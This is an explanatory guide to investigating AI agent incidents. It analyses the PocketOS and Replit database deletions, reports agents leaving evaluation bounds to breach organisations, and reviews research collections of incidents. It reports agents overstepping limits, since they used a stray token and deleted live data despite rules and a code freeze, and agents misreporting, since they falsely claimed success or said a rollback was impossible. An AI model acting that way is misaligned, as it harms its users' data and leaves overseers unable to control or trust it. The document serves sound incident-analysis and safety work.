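In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended bounds and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

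Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the earliest took place at least three months before the disclosure. The test machines should have been isolated, but according to TechRadar's article, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left them connected to the live internet.

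The same article describes three more delays:

- One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach that affected a government Medicare portal.
- Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

These figures come from an opinion piece by an executive whose company sells security services, so the companies involved or the Australian government would be better sources for the exact intervals. If the figures are right, an organisation that kept logs for 90 days would have had 18 days left to examine the Philadelphia case and six to examine the Australian one, and would already have lost the evidence in the Google case.

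Automatic monitoring alone won't close these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The retailer needs an address where outsiders can report a problem, and staff who know that a complaint about a missing account may concern the agent. Its records should also give separate dates for when the event happened, when someone noticed it, when staff contained it and when the affected people heard about it, so that the retailer can measure the delays.

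Once someone notices an incident, legal reporting deadlines start to matter. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A US Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

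One lost shopping account would probably meet none of these definitions, and neither would most near misses. The EU's definition depends mainly on harm that has already happened. California's is partly an exception because it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses.

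Voluntary sharing has to fill much of that gap. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. They also invite organisations to report control incidents and near misses to NIST and NSA, emphasising what the agent did without authorisation and why. Companies have reasons not to share, including legal liability and trade secrets. European aviation rules combine mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment, which suggests that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the people who report.

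### A sample record

The record below covers the near-miss version of the Maria Lopez case, in which the database rejected the deletion because the wrong customer had an order in transit. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The support agent tried to delete the wrong customer's account. No data changed. |
| Dates | Happened 14 September 2026, 10:42. Noticed 15 September, 09:10. Delete permission suspended 15 September, 09:25. |
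| How staff found out | The customer who had asked for the deletion wrote back to say she could still log in. |
| Request | Delete the account of the person who opened the ticket. The agent received her name but not her customer number. |
| Actions | Searched by name. Sent a delete command for account 20817. The request concerned account 53304. |
| What stopped it | A database rule that protects accounts with an order in transit. |
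| Agent's own account | Told the customer that her account had been deleted. The database log shows a rejection. |
| Possible harm | Permanent loss of another customer's account and order history. |
| Versions | Support agent 3.2, with the supplier's model version and harness build attached. Last change: new search tool, 9 September. |
| Access | Allowed: delete any customer record. Used: one attempted deletion. |
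| Autonomy | Allowed: deletion without approval. In effect: nobody saw the command before it ran. |
| Source of the action | The operator's task. A reviewer read the full input and found no outside instructions. |
| Exposure | 50,000 deletion requests in the past 30 days, five of them with a shared name. |
| Evidence | Model, harness and database logs, in storage the agent can't reach. Automatic erasure suspended. Two named investigators may read the reasoning trace. |
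| Still unknown | The database returned two records. Did both reach the model? Why did the closing message claim success? |

The record has no field for the cause because the staff don't know it on the morning of 15 September, and a guess written into the form would tend to steer whoever investigates. The entry on what stopped the deletion is especially important, because the rule that stopped it exists to protect deliveries. If the parcel had arrived a day earlier, the other customer would have lost her account, so the retailer should investigate this near miss as thoroughly as it would a real deletion.

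A first report to the model supplier can be much shorter. It needs the times, the versions, the session identifier, a description of the search and delete tools, and a redacted log that replaces both customers' names with the same code. The supplier can use the identifier to find its own logs and preserve them before they expire.

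## How to find the causes of one failure

The database returned two customers named Maria Lopez, but the retailer's record of its near miss doesn't show whether both reached the model. If the harness passed on only one, the harness needs repair. If the model received both and picked one, the problem is how it handled them. The ticket gave the agent a name but no customer number, so a better ticket might have prevented the mistake in either case.

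Ezell and colleagues sort causes like these into three kinds. System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, its training methods, its standing instructions and its harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular deployment, and include how clearly someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could get. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did, such as missing an input, misinterpreting it, choosing a bad course of action, or carrying out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to sort behaviour, not to imply a human-like mind.

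System and contextual factors make a cognitive error more likely, and the cognitive error immediately precedes the harm. At the retailer, a harness that passes on only the first match (system) and a ticket without a customer number (context) could lead the agent to mistake the wrong record for the right one (understanding) and then delete it. An investigator starts at the deletion and works backwards. The boundaries between the three kinds of factor can blur, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor wherever it best helps someone find a repair. The investigator can use these categories to form hypotheses, but then has to check them against the logs.

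### Two older methods

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), from aviation, has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. At the retailer, the unsafe act is the wrong delete command and the precondition is the missing customer number. Unsafe supervision might be a manager who let the agent delete accounts without review, and an organisational influence might be a launch date that left no time to build a review step. Ezell and colleagues used HFACS as a model, but none of their three categories is specifically for supervision or management. An investigator who uses only their list could fail to ask who approved the agent's permissions.

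Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a different approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands, receives feedback and acts on a picture of what it controls. It may be a person, a program or an organisation. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as "delete only the account of the customer who asked". This can happen even if nothing breaks, because a command that makes sense given the controller's picture can be dangerous if that picture is wrong. The investigator therefore asks what each controller was responsible for, what picture it acted on, and what feedback would have corrected that picture.

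HFACS gives causes fixed labels, which makes them easier to count across cases. STAMP is better suited to failures in which every part worked as its builders intended, and the data loss at PocketOS was largely this kind of failure.

### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 (the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page), a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted by Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account on X a day later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

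By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when its login details didn't match what the system expected. It then found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to erase the volume's backups too.

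PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he was still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway was able to, and according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane announced on Sunday that he had his data back.

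Each account comes from an interested party. Crane wrote during the crisis, before the recovery, and had already contacted lawyers. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which defends a product that Railway sells. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so the available information about Cursor's role comes from a customer who blames it.

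### From the mismatch to the token

The agent could have stopped at the credential mismatch and asked. PocketOS could have given it staging credentials that worked. Cursor and Anthropic could have made the agent more likely to stop when access fails. The evidence that any of this would have worked is thin. Crane says his project rules and Cursor's standing instructions both told the agent to avoid destructive actions, but it went ahead anyway. A differently worded rule might have worked better, but nobody has published a test of this.

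The token is better documented. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete volumes. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when people on social media said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he replied that the agent had "found it". That is a fair answer to an accusation of recklessness, but an agent has access to every working credential it can read, whether or not anyone intended that. PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read. Both sides agree that the token was in a stored file and that the agent used it, so this would have closed that route, though the agent might have found another.

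Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every Railway token has full powers, with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest scope available, although he concedes that Railway's design made it the easiest kind to create. Railway's documentation mostly supports him. A copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* from August 2025, eight months before the deletion, distinguished team tokens from personal tokens, which give access to all of a user's resources.

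However, a narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway's current guide lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one environment in one project, but none is limited to a kind of operation, such as managing domains. If Crane needed to manage domains for his live services, he would have needed a token for the live environment, which also contained the volume. It is unclear whether such a token could delete a volume. About two years earlier, a Railway user called pascal had found that Railway rejected some requests made with a project token, even within that token's own project. Railway could test this by running the same deletion with a project token on a test volume. Until someone does, a narrower token is only a plausible remedy.

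Nobody has publicly explained how the agent came to target the live volume while working in staging. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The activity log should show where it got the volume's identifier, perhaps from a settings file or a list that Railway returned. If staging and production shared an identifier in PocketOS's settings, that would be a separate cause and need its own fix.

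### From the deletion to the recovery

Crane and Railway agree about the deletion itself. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions through the API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out their requests, and it handled the agent's request like any other script's. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

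This repair has the strongest evidence in the case. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so with a 48-hour delay he could have undone it almost immediately. The delay was also feasible, because Railway had already built it and applied it elsewhere. But it covers only deletions made through Railway, so Abdelwahab's assurance that the problem "can't happen moving forward" holds for those deletions and not for an agent that connects to the database and empties it table by table.

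Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. That would probably have prevented the deletion, since nobody at PocketOS wanted the volume gone. A prompt to type the volume's name would not have been enough on its own, because the agent could have typed the name itself.

The backups are disputed too. Crane says that Railway stored them in the volume they were meant to protect, so one deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. Yet Railway had warned customers since at least December 2024 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and in August 2026, months after the recovery, it was still telling them that these backups don't protect against deleting the volume. The simplest reading is that customers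 couldn't count on the backups visible to them, but Railway also held hidden copies. None of the companies has said which copy the recovered data came from.

PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data with another provider, which would have limited the loss whatever Railway did. Railway could have stored its customers' backups apart from the volumes. Either change would have made the deletion a much smaller problem, though neither would have prevented it.

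The last cause was the delay before recovery began. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Much of the weekend's harm therefore came from the delay in reaching someone who could start the recovery. It is unclear when Cooper learned of the problem. Crane's first post quotes a reply from him on X, but Crane later said that Cooper acted the moment he found out. An emergency line to staff who can restore deleted data might have saved Saturday's bookings, and only Railway could have provided one.

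### Why "the model made a mistake" is too early to stop

*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database. The OECD notes that the entry doesn't represent its views. The entry isn't wrong, since the agent did misjudge what it was deleting. But anyone who stops at that explanation has only two remedies, a better model or a firmer instruction. Crane had already tried both, using what he considered the best model on sale and giving it explicit safety rules.

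In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the agent made an error of understanding (it mistook a live volume for a staging one) and probably an error of decision-making (it deleted something when it could have asked). The contextual factors behind these errors were a credential that didn't match, a powerful token the agent could access, and perhaps an ambiguous identifier. Cursor's harness is a possible system factor. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but Crane doesn't say whether he had switched them on or whether an approval prompt appeared. We therefore can't tell whether a safeguard failed or was never running.

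A STAMP analysis shows what the people and companies assumed. Crane believed his token was for managing domains and his backups were safe. Railway had built its API on the assumption that it would be called by scripts whose owners knew what they were requesting. Each assumption was reasonable until an agent acted on its interpretation of a task, using a credential meant for other work. HFACS would add questions about PocketOS, such as who was responsible for its stored credentials and whether anyone had practised a recovery. Crane's post doesn't cover either.

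Ignoring the model would also be a mistake. An agent that looks for another credential when its own fails is a problem wherever it runs, and most places it runs won't have a 48-hour delay. A good analysis recommends actions for the model's developer and the maker of the harness, who can reduce how often this happens, and for the customer and the host, who can limit the damage.

### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

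In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent told him he couldn't roll the database back, but when he tried, the rollback worked.

| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
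|---|---|---|
| Instruction in force | A freeze on all changes | General rules against destructive actions |
| Route to the live data | Access that Replit gave the agent | A token that PocketOS had made for another job |
| Misleading sign about recovery | The agent said a rollback was impossible | Railway's dashboard made the backups look unavailable |
| Who could change the design | Mainly Replit, which ran the agent and the hosting | PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, each in part |
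| Outcome | Lemkin recovered the data | Railway recovered the data |

In both cases, an agent doing development work could reach live data, and written instructions were the only safeguard against damage. Each time, the customer also had wrong information about recovery when accurate information mattered most.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. Replit could move quickly because it controlled most of the system. It began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also started working on a mode that lets the agent discuss and plan but not change code, and on making the agent consult Replit's documentation. Masad also pointed customers to a one-click restore.

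Separation addresses what happened to Lemkin, since an agent with no route to live data can't delete it. But PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, which didn't protect its live data because the same token worked in both environments. A company that copied Replit's repair without checking its credentials could still lose its data the same way. The planning mode also protects data only if the harness enforces it. Crane cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its Plan Mode, after an agent deleted files despite an instruction to stop.

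### Hindsight

People who know how a failure turned out tend to notice the warnings that pointed to it and overlook the hundreds of others. Railway's sentence about wiping volumes, which now reads like a prediction, was one item in a list of caveats on 23 April, next to a note about slightly stale file sizes. Crane's claim that the failure was "inevitable" shows the same hindsight bias, because many companies presumably kept similar tokens in similar files that week and lost nothing.

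Investigators can guard against hindsight by looking for documents that predate the failure and show what people knew. One is the thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, which was already up in March 2026. In it, a customer, tlonny, worried about erasing live data by accident and asked Railway how to protect backups when a volume is wiped. So Railway could have foreseen the danger to backups. Nothing comparable has surfaced to show that PocketOS knew what its token could do, although it could have found out by checking the documentation.

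Investigators can also ask what else the same person was dealing with at the time. If the retailer's staff had 40 open warnings about the agent in the week before the Lopez deletion, "they ignored the warning about duplicate names" is a poor explanation. A better one might be that the retailer had no way to rank its warnings.

### The cause that is easiest to fix

People tend to blame a failure on whatever is quickest to fix. "The instructions were unclear" is an attractive finding because adding a line to the agent's instructions takes a minute, but PocketOS already had such lines. Railway's delay was also quick to add, and it was a good repair, but the design that led Crane to create a token with full permissions was harder to change. Abdelwahab says only that Railway will revisit it.

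Investigators may also be tempted to pick a cause that somebody else has to fix. Crane's post ends with five minimum changes for the industry, all for vendors. Railway's post focuses on the agent and on a token that its customer had left on disk. Both posts are useful, and each points to repairs that the other leaves out.

It makes sense to do easy repairs first, as long as the list of causes was complete before anyone considered how hard each one would be to fix. It also helps to mark how certain each cause is. Sidhu and colleagues describe a classification scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which labels each technical cause "known" or "potential". For PocketOS, the token's scope and the missing delay are known causes. A fault in Cursor's guardrails is only a potential cause, and it should stay on the list until Cursor or PocketOS produces the settings.

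### The agent's explanation of itself

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what he calls a confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed, failed to check, and broken every principle it was given. Crane treats this as testimony, "the agent on the record, in writing". News reports repeated it widely.

An agent's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence about the cause. A language model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, from what is in its prompt. When this agent explained itself, its prompt already included a record of the database deletion and a question from the angry owner, so an apology listing broken rules was likely whatever caused the deletion. Even a reasoning trace written before an action can misrepresent how the model arrived at it, and an explanation written afterwards, in answer to a leading question, deserves less trust.

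The confession is also flawed. It quotes a general rule against guessing, but the only rule it quotes about destructive actions covers commands to *git*, a tool that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command. The agent may have broken the spirit of that rule, but a reader who trusted the confession would conclude that a clear rule against such deletions had failed, when perhaps no rule clearly covered them, a problem that would need a different fix.

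Agents can be wrong about the basic facts, too. Replit's agent said that a rollback was impossible. In May 2026, a Railway customer reported the opposite kind of error in danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*. Railway's own agent had told the customer that it had erased a volume with all its data. Railway's support bot read the customer's screenshots as showing that the change had been discarded, so the deletion never took effect. (A bot's reading of a screenshot isn't strong evidence either, and Railway's deletion log would settle it.)

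Such statements are better used as leads. The PocketOS agent said it hadn't read Railway's documentation before acting, and investigators can check the activity log to see whether it opened those pages. It also said it was trying to fix the credential mismatch, and they can check whether the order of its tool calls fits that explanation. Crane and Railway describe the agent's purpose in similar terms, but if both descriptions came from the agent's confession, they count as only one piece of evidence.

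### Running the agent again

An obvious check, giving the agent the same task again, may well not reproduce the volume's deletion. As with the retailer's old ticket, the agent may have changed since the failure, and even an unchanged agent can respond differently because a model usually picks each word partly at random. The agent's surroundings also matter, because if PocketOS has fixed the credential mismatch, the agent never reaches the point where it went wrong.

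A single clean rerun provides almost no information about a rare failure. If the agent makes the mistake with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 100 runs, the chance that 100 reruns all go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 clean runs to bring that down to 5%. A team's failure to reproduce the mistake is therefore weak evidence that the agent is fine, unless the team reports how many times it tried.

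Repeated runs are more useful for comparing conditions. Suppose PocketOS builds a copy of its system with invented data, recreates the credential mismatch, and runs the agent 200 times in each of three versions. The results here are made up:

| Version | Runs in which the agent tried to delete the live volume | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| As on 24 April | 12 of 200 | 12 |
| With an added rule against deleting volumes | 5 of 200 | 5 |
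| With a token that can manage only domains | 11 of 200 | 0 |

The domain-only token prevents the harm but leaves the agent's behaviour about the same. The added rule seems to help, but the difference between 12 deletions and 5 could well be chance at this number of runs, and five is still a lot. A team that recorded only successful deletions would miss that the agent keeps trying to delete, which matters if it also works somewhere with a less restricted token.

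Full reruns are slow, and most of each one has nothing to do with the failure. If the retailer saved the complete prompt from just before the delete command, it can submit that prompt to the same model several hundred times and count how often the model responds with a delete command. It can then change one thing, such as adding the second Maria Lopez to the search results, and count again. This tests one step without a full rerun, but it doesn't measure how often the agent reaches that step in ordinary use.

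Even a clear result shows what the agent tends to do, not what happened in the original failure. If the agent picks the wrong customer in 30% of runs when it sees one record and in 1% when it sees both, the harness becomes the most likely cause. But only that day's log can show whether the harness dropped the second record at 10:42 on 14 September.

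## How to compare many incidents

The retailer may learn from its logs that the harness dropped the second Maria Lopez, but that explains only one near miss. To find out whether broad credentials or name searches often lead to wrong deletions, the retailer has to compare its case with many others. Counting news stories isn't enough, because several may describe the same event and most leave out the details it needs. Researchers published at least five large collections of agent failures in 2026, and their methods are a good guide to making such comparisons.

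### Deciding which cases belong

The retailer first has to set rules for which incidents to include, because every later count depends on them. It has to decide whether a chatbot is an agent, whether near misses count, and whether to include an attack that a researcher has only demonstrated.

People can disagree about such questions without realising it. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), two people judged which GitHub projects were agent software. Their agreement was only 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements and tightened the criteria, their agreement rose to 0.83 in a second round. One person sorting the projects alone would probably not have noticed that the criteria were vague.

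Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started with 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Searches by product name, tag and title produced 979 records, 29 of them duplicates. The researchers read the sources behind the remaining 950. They excluded a case if its subject wasn't an agent, if the agent caused no actual failure or harm, or if the failure didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. When two authors applied the rules separately to 50 cases, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85.

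They also checked what their searches had missed. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the searches hadn't picked up, they found 23 that qualified. At that rate the searches missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all that qualified. But all 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of failure types seems close to complete.

A collector also needs more than one source. The two repositories together held 30 different incidents with "agent" in the title, and only six appeared in both.

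### Removing duplicates and checking the facts

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. To find duplicates, they looked for candidates that had similar titles or shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or both a vendor and a date. A person reviewed each possible match, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

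Merging can also combine separate incidents. If the same product causes two companies to lose databases in the same week, a search for similar titles may treat the losses as one event. Kumar and colleagues published every merge decision so that others can check them.

A collector also has to decide what one record represents. In the registry, a record may be an event, a campaign of attacks or a software vulnerability. A malicious add-on with thousands of downloads therefore counts the same as one deleted folder, and the registry's percentages are shares of records rather than of victims.

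The facts of each incident need checking before anyone labels it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compiled a catalogue called ROGUE-AI, using AI agents to find reports and compare each one with the most detailed source available. Of 253 incidents, 168 matched their sources and 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was reported in a headline as an AI agent deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

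That left 244 verified incidents. The researchers kept the 199 where the harm came from an action the agent chose and where someone could reproduce the incident without training a model. They left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent's owner was malicious.

### Labelling each case

The next step, called coding, is to give each case labels from a written list. Wang, Zhu and colleagues built their list from 200 incidents. They wrote a short description of what went wrong in each, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups more than sixteen times before settling on 12 "failure modes". Each mode's definition includes criteria for distinguishing it from similar modes.

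Studies also differ in how many labels they allow per case. Wang, Zhu and colleagues allow several, as does *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), so the percentages in these studies can add up to more than 100. ROGUE-AI gives each incident one root cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. Under that rule, the Maria Lopez deletion is a "wrong target", and the credential that gave access to the whole database isn't counted. Any collection that records only one cause per incident will undercount how often broad credentials contribute to accidents.

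### Checking that coders agree

If two people label the same cases separately, the share on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability, because they would agree on some cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder used each label.

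ROGUE-AI shows why correcting for chance agreement matters. Wang, Alam and colleagues had a model relabel 72 incidents without seeing the existing labels. The model matched the existing labels on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents (92%) and on the root cause in only 55 (76%), yet the kappas were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.70. Most of the incidents had no attacker, so two coders would agree on that question by chance about three-quarters of the time. They would agree on the root cause by chance only about a fifth of the time, because there were many causes to choose from.

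The other collections checked their coding in different ways:

- Wang, Zhu and colleagues had two people separately code 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and was 0.95 for the agent's autonomy.
- Al Hasan and Biswas trained two coders on 100 reports, then compared them with the first author on two further sets. The kappas were 0.93 and 1.00, which shows that people can learn the scheme but not that it's the best one.
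- Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records. This reviewer could see the existing labels, so they reported no agreement figure.

Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. Two coders who read the same mistaken news story will both label it wrongly, and two AI models may tend to make the same mistakes. Two models produced ROGUE-AI's original labels, and a third settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. One of the researchers then read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. That is reassuring, but if the process mislabelled one incident in ten, a check of this size would still find no errors about 4% of the time.

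### Keeping "unknown" as a value

Kumar and colleagues mark whether a safeguard worked as unknown in 390 of the registry's 487 records, because the sources don't show it. If they had entered "no safeguard" instead, a reader would conclude that at least 80% of the agents had none. Dropping the 390 records would also mislead readers, because the other 97 are the ones that somebody happened to describe in more detail. Kumar and colleagues therefore leave safeguards out of their statistics.

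The registry's field for an agent's tool access is unknown in every record, so the retailer can't use it to find out how often agents had more access than their tasks required.

Some labels are uncertain even when the source is detailed. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Among the records they classed as agent actions, 33% involved real harm. They found that this share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how the debatable records were classified.

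### What each collection counts

| Source | Unit counted | Selection | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A public record of an event, campaign or vulnerability | 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, merged into 487 records | Real harm in 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues (ROGUE-AI) | An incident caused by an action the agent chose | 253 incidents found on the web, 199 eligible | Untrusted instructions caused 41% overall, but 62 of the 72 incidents in the wild had no attacker |
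| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | A harmful breakdown between a person and a deployed AI system | 3,754 repository records, 695 eligible | 12 failure modes, led by agents exceeding what the user had delegated (261 incidents) |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | A safety failure that a user reported during ordinary coding work | 16,586 GitHub issues, 547 confirmed failures | Broken instructions or constraints in 40.4%, destructive operations in 24.5% |
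| Shah and colleagues | A software fault, whether or not it harmed anyone | A sample of 385 from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 agentic systems | Data schema mismatches caused 28.0%, dependency drift 21.9% |

These percentages aren't comparable because each has a different denominator. A data schema mismatch, where one component produces data in a form the next doesn't expect, might only stop an agent from starting. So might dependency drift, where a change in outside software breaks a system that relies on it. Shah and colleagues' figures can help a developer decide what to test in a harness, but they don't show what causes accidents.

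Al Hasan and Biswas's 547 failures are 3.3% of their 16,586 issues, but this also isn't the rate at which coding agents fail. An issue is a message to the developers, often a bug report or feature request, and people rarely write one to say that a task went well. Bug fixing and setup accounted for more than 65% of the failures. Al Hasan and Biswas note that this isn't a failure rate per task, but then conclude that letting an agent change a codebase makes a breakdown more likely. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from their data. If bug fixing and setup make up the same share of what people ask coding agents to do, those tasks are no riskier than the rest.

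Wang, Zhu and colleagues use "agent" broadly, so their 695 incidents include chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of them, a person was involved in each step. The second most common failure mode overall is "unclear provenance", in which people can't tell where information came from. Among the 242 incidents with high autonomy, "no timely intervention" ranks second, up from sixth overall. A company that applied the overall ranking to an unattended agent might work on labelling sources before building a way to stop or undo actions, which it needs first.

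### How selection changes the lesson

Untrusted instructions, a label that covers prompt injection, are the most common root cause in ROGUE-AI, accounting for 82 of the 199 incidents (41%). A retailer that saw only this figure might spend most of its safety budget on filters for malicious text.

The mix of incidents in the catalogue varies greatly with the kind of evidence behind them. In 89 incidents, researchers demonstrated an attack on a product already on sale, and 76 of these (85%) were prompt injections. Another 72 incidents caused harm in real use. Of these, 62 had no attacker and only two (3%) were prompt injections. The remaining 38 incidents came from vendors' own evaluations and from reports of attack campaigns.

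The 41% share therefore depends heavily on how many demonstrations researchers publish. Excluding the 89 demonstrations lowers it to 5% (six of 110), even though the deployed agents are the same.

The incidents in the wild suggest different fixes. The most common causes were a wrong target (23 incidents) and unchecked authority (21). Unchecked authority means that an agent took a high-impact action that would normally need a confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 incidents. The Maria Lopez deletion is this kind of failure. It involved no malicious text, so a filter for such text would not have stopped it.

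The finding that most incidents had no attacker is fairly robust to labelling errors. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents, its attacker label differed from the original in six. Even if all six had been wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have had none. The relabelling wasn't a fully independent check, though, because the same model had settled disagreements over the original labels.

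Prompt injection still needs attention. A company may never find out that its agent has leaked data to an attacker, whereas someone whose photographs disappear will notice. Wang, Alam and colleagues also put the ten attack campaigns in a separate group from the 72 incidents in the wild, and combining the two lowers the share without an attacker from 86% to 76%. And when researchers report an attack privately and the vendor fixes it, that attack may never cause harm in the wild. Demonstrations are good evidence of what an attacker could do, and the retailer should use them to design tests. The incidents in the wild are a better guide to which of its own past failures the retailer should look for first.

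### Why the registry's 24% isn't a risk estimate

Kumar and colleagues record harm as "realised" only if a real person or organisation suffered it. Replit's deletion of a live database qualifies, but the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability EchoLeak doesn't, because nobody documented harm to a customer. In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm.

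The registry's own breakdown shows why the 24% figure is not the chance that an agent's failure will hurt someone.

| How the failure became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Vulnerability found and disclosed | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
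| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

None of the four groups has a share near the overall 24%. That figure is an average of very high and very low shares, so it depends on the size of each group. If researchers had published twice as many vulnerabilities and demonstrations, with the same small share causing harm, the overall share would fall to about 15% without anyone being safer.

A single publisher can change the share of records with realised harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm, and leaving them out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The registry also doesn't count exposure, so nobody can use it to calculate how often agents cause harm.

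The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval for important actions and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. But disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, make up 23 of the 25 approval records and only 26 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue so that each group had the same mix of sources, the shares with realised harm were 41% and 45%. They warn that there are too few approval cases for a reliable estimate. This comparison therefore isn't evidence that approval prompts prevent harm, though they may.

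Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence what they collect and how they label it. This is another reason to rely more on individual records, which readers can check against their sources, than on the totals.

### Where the taxonomies agree

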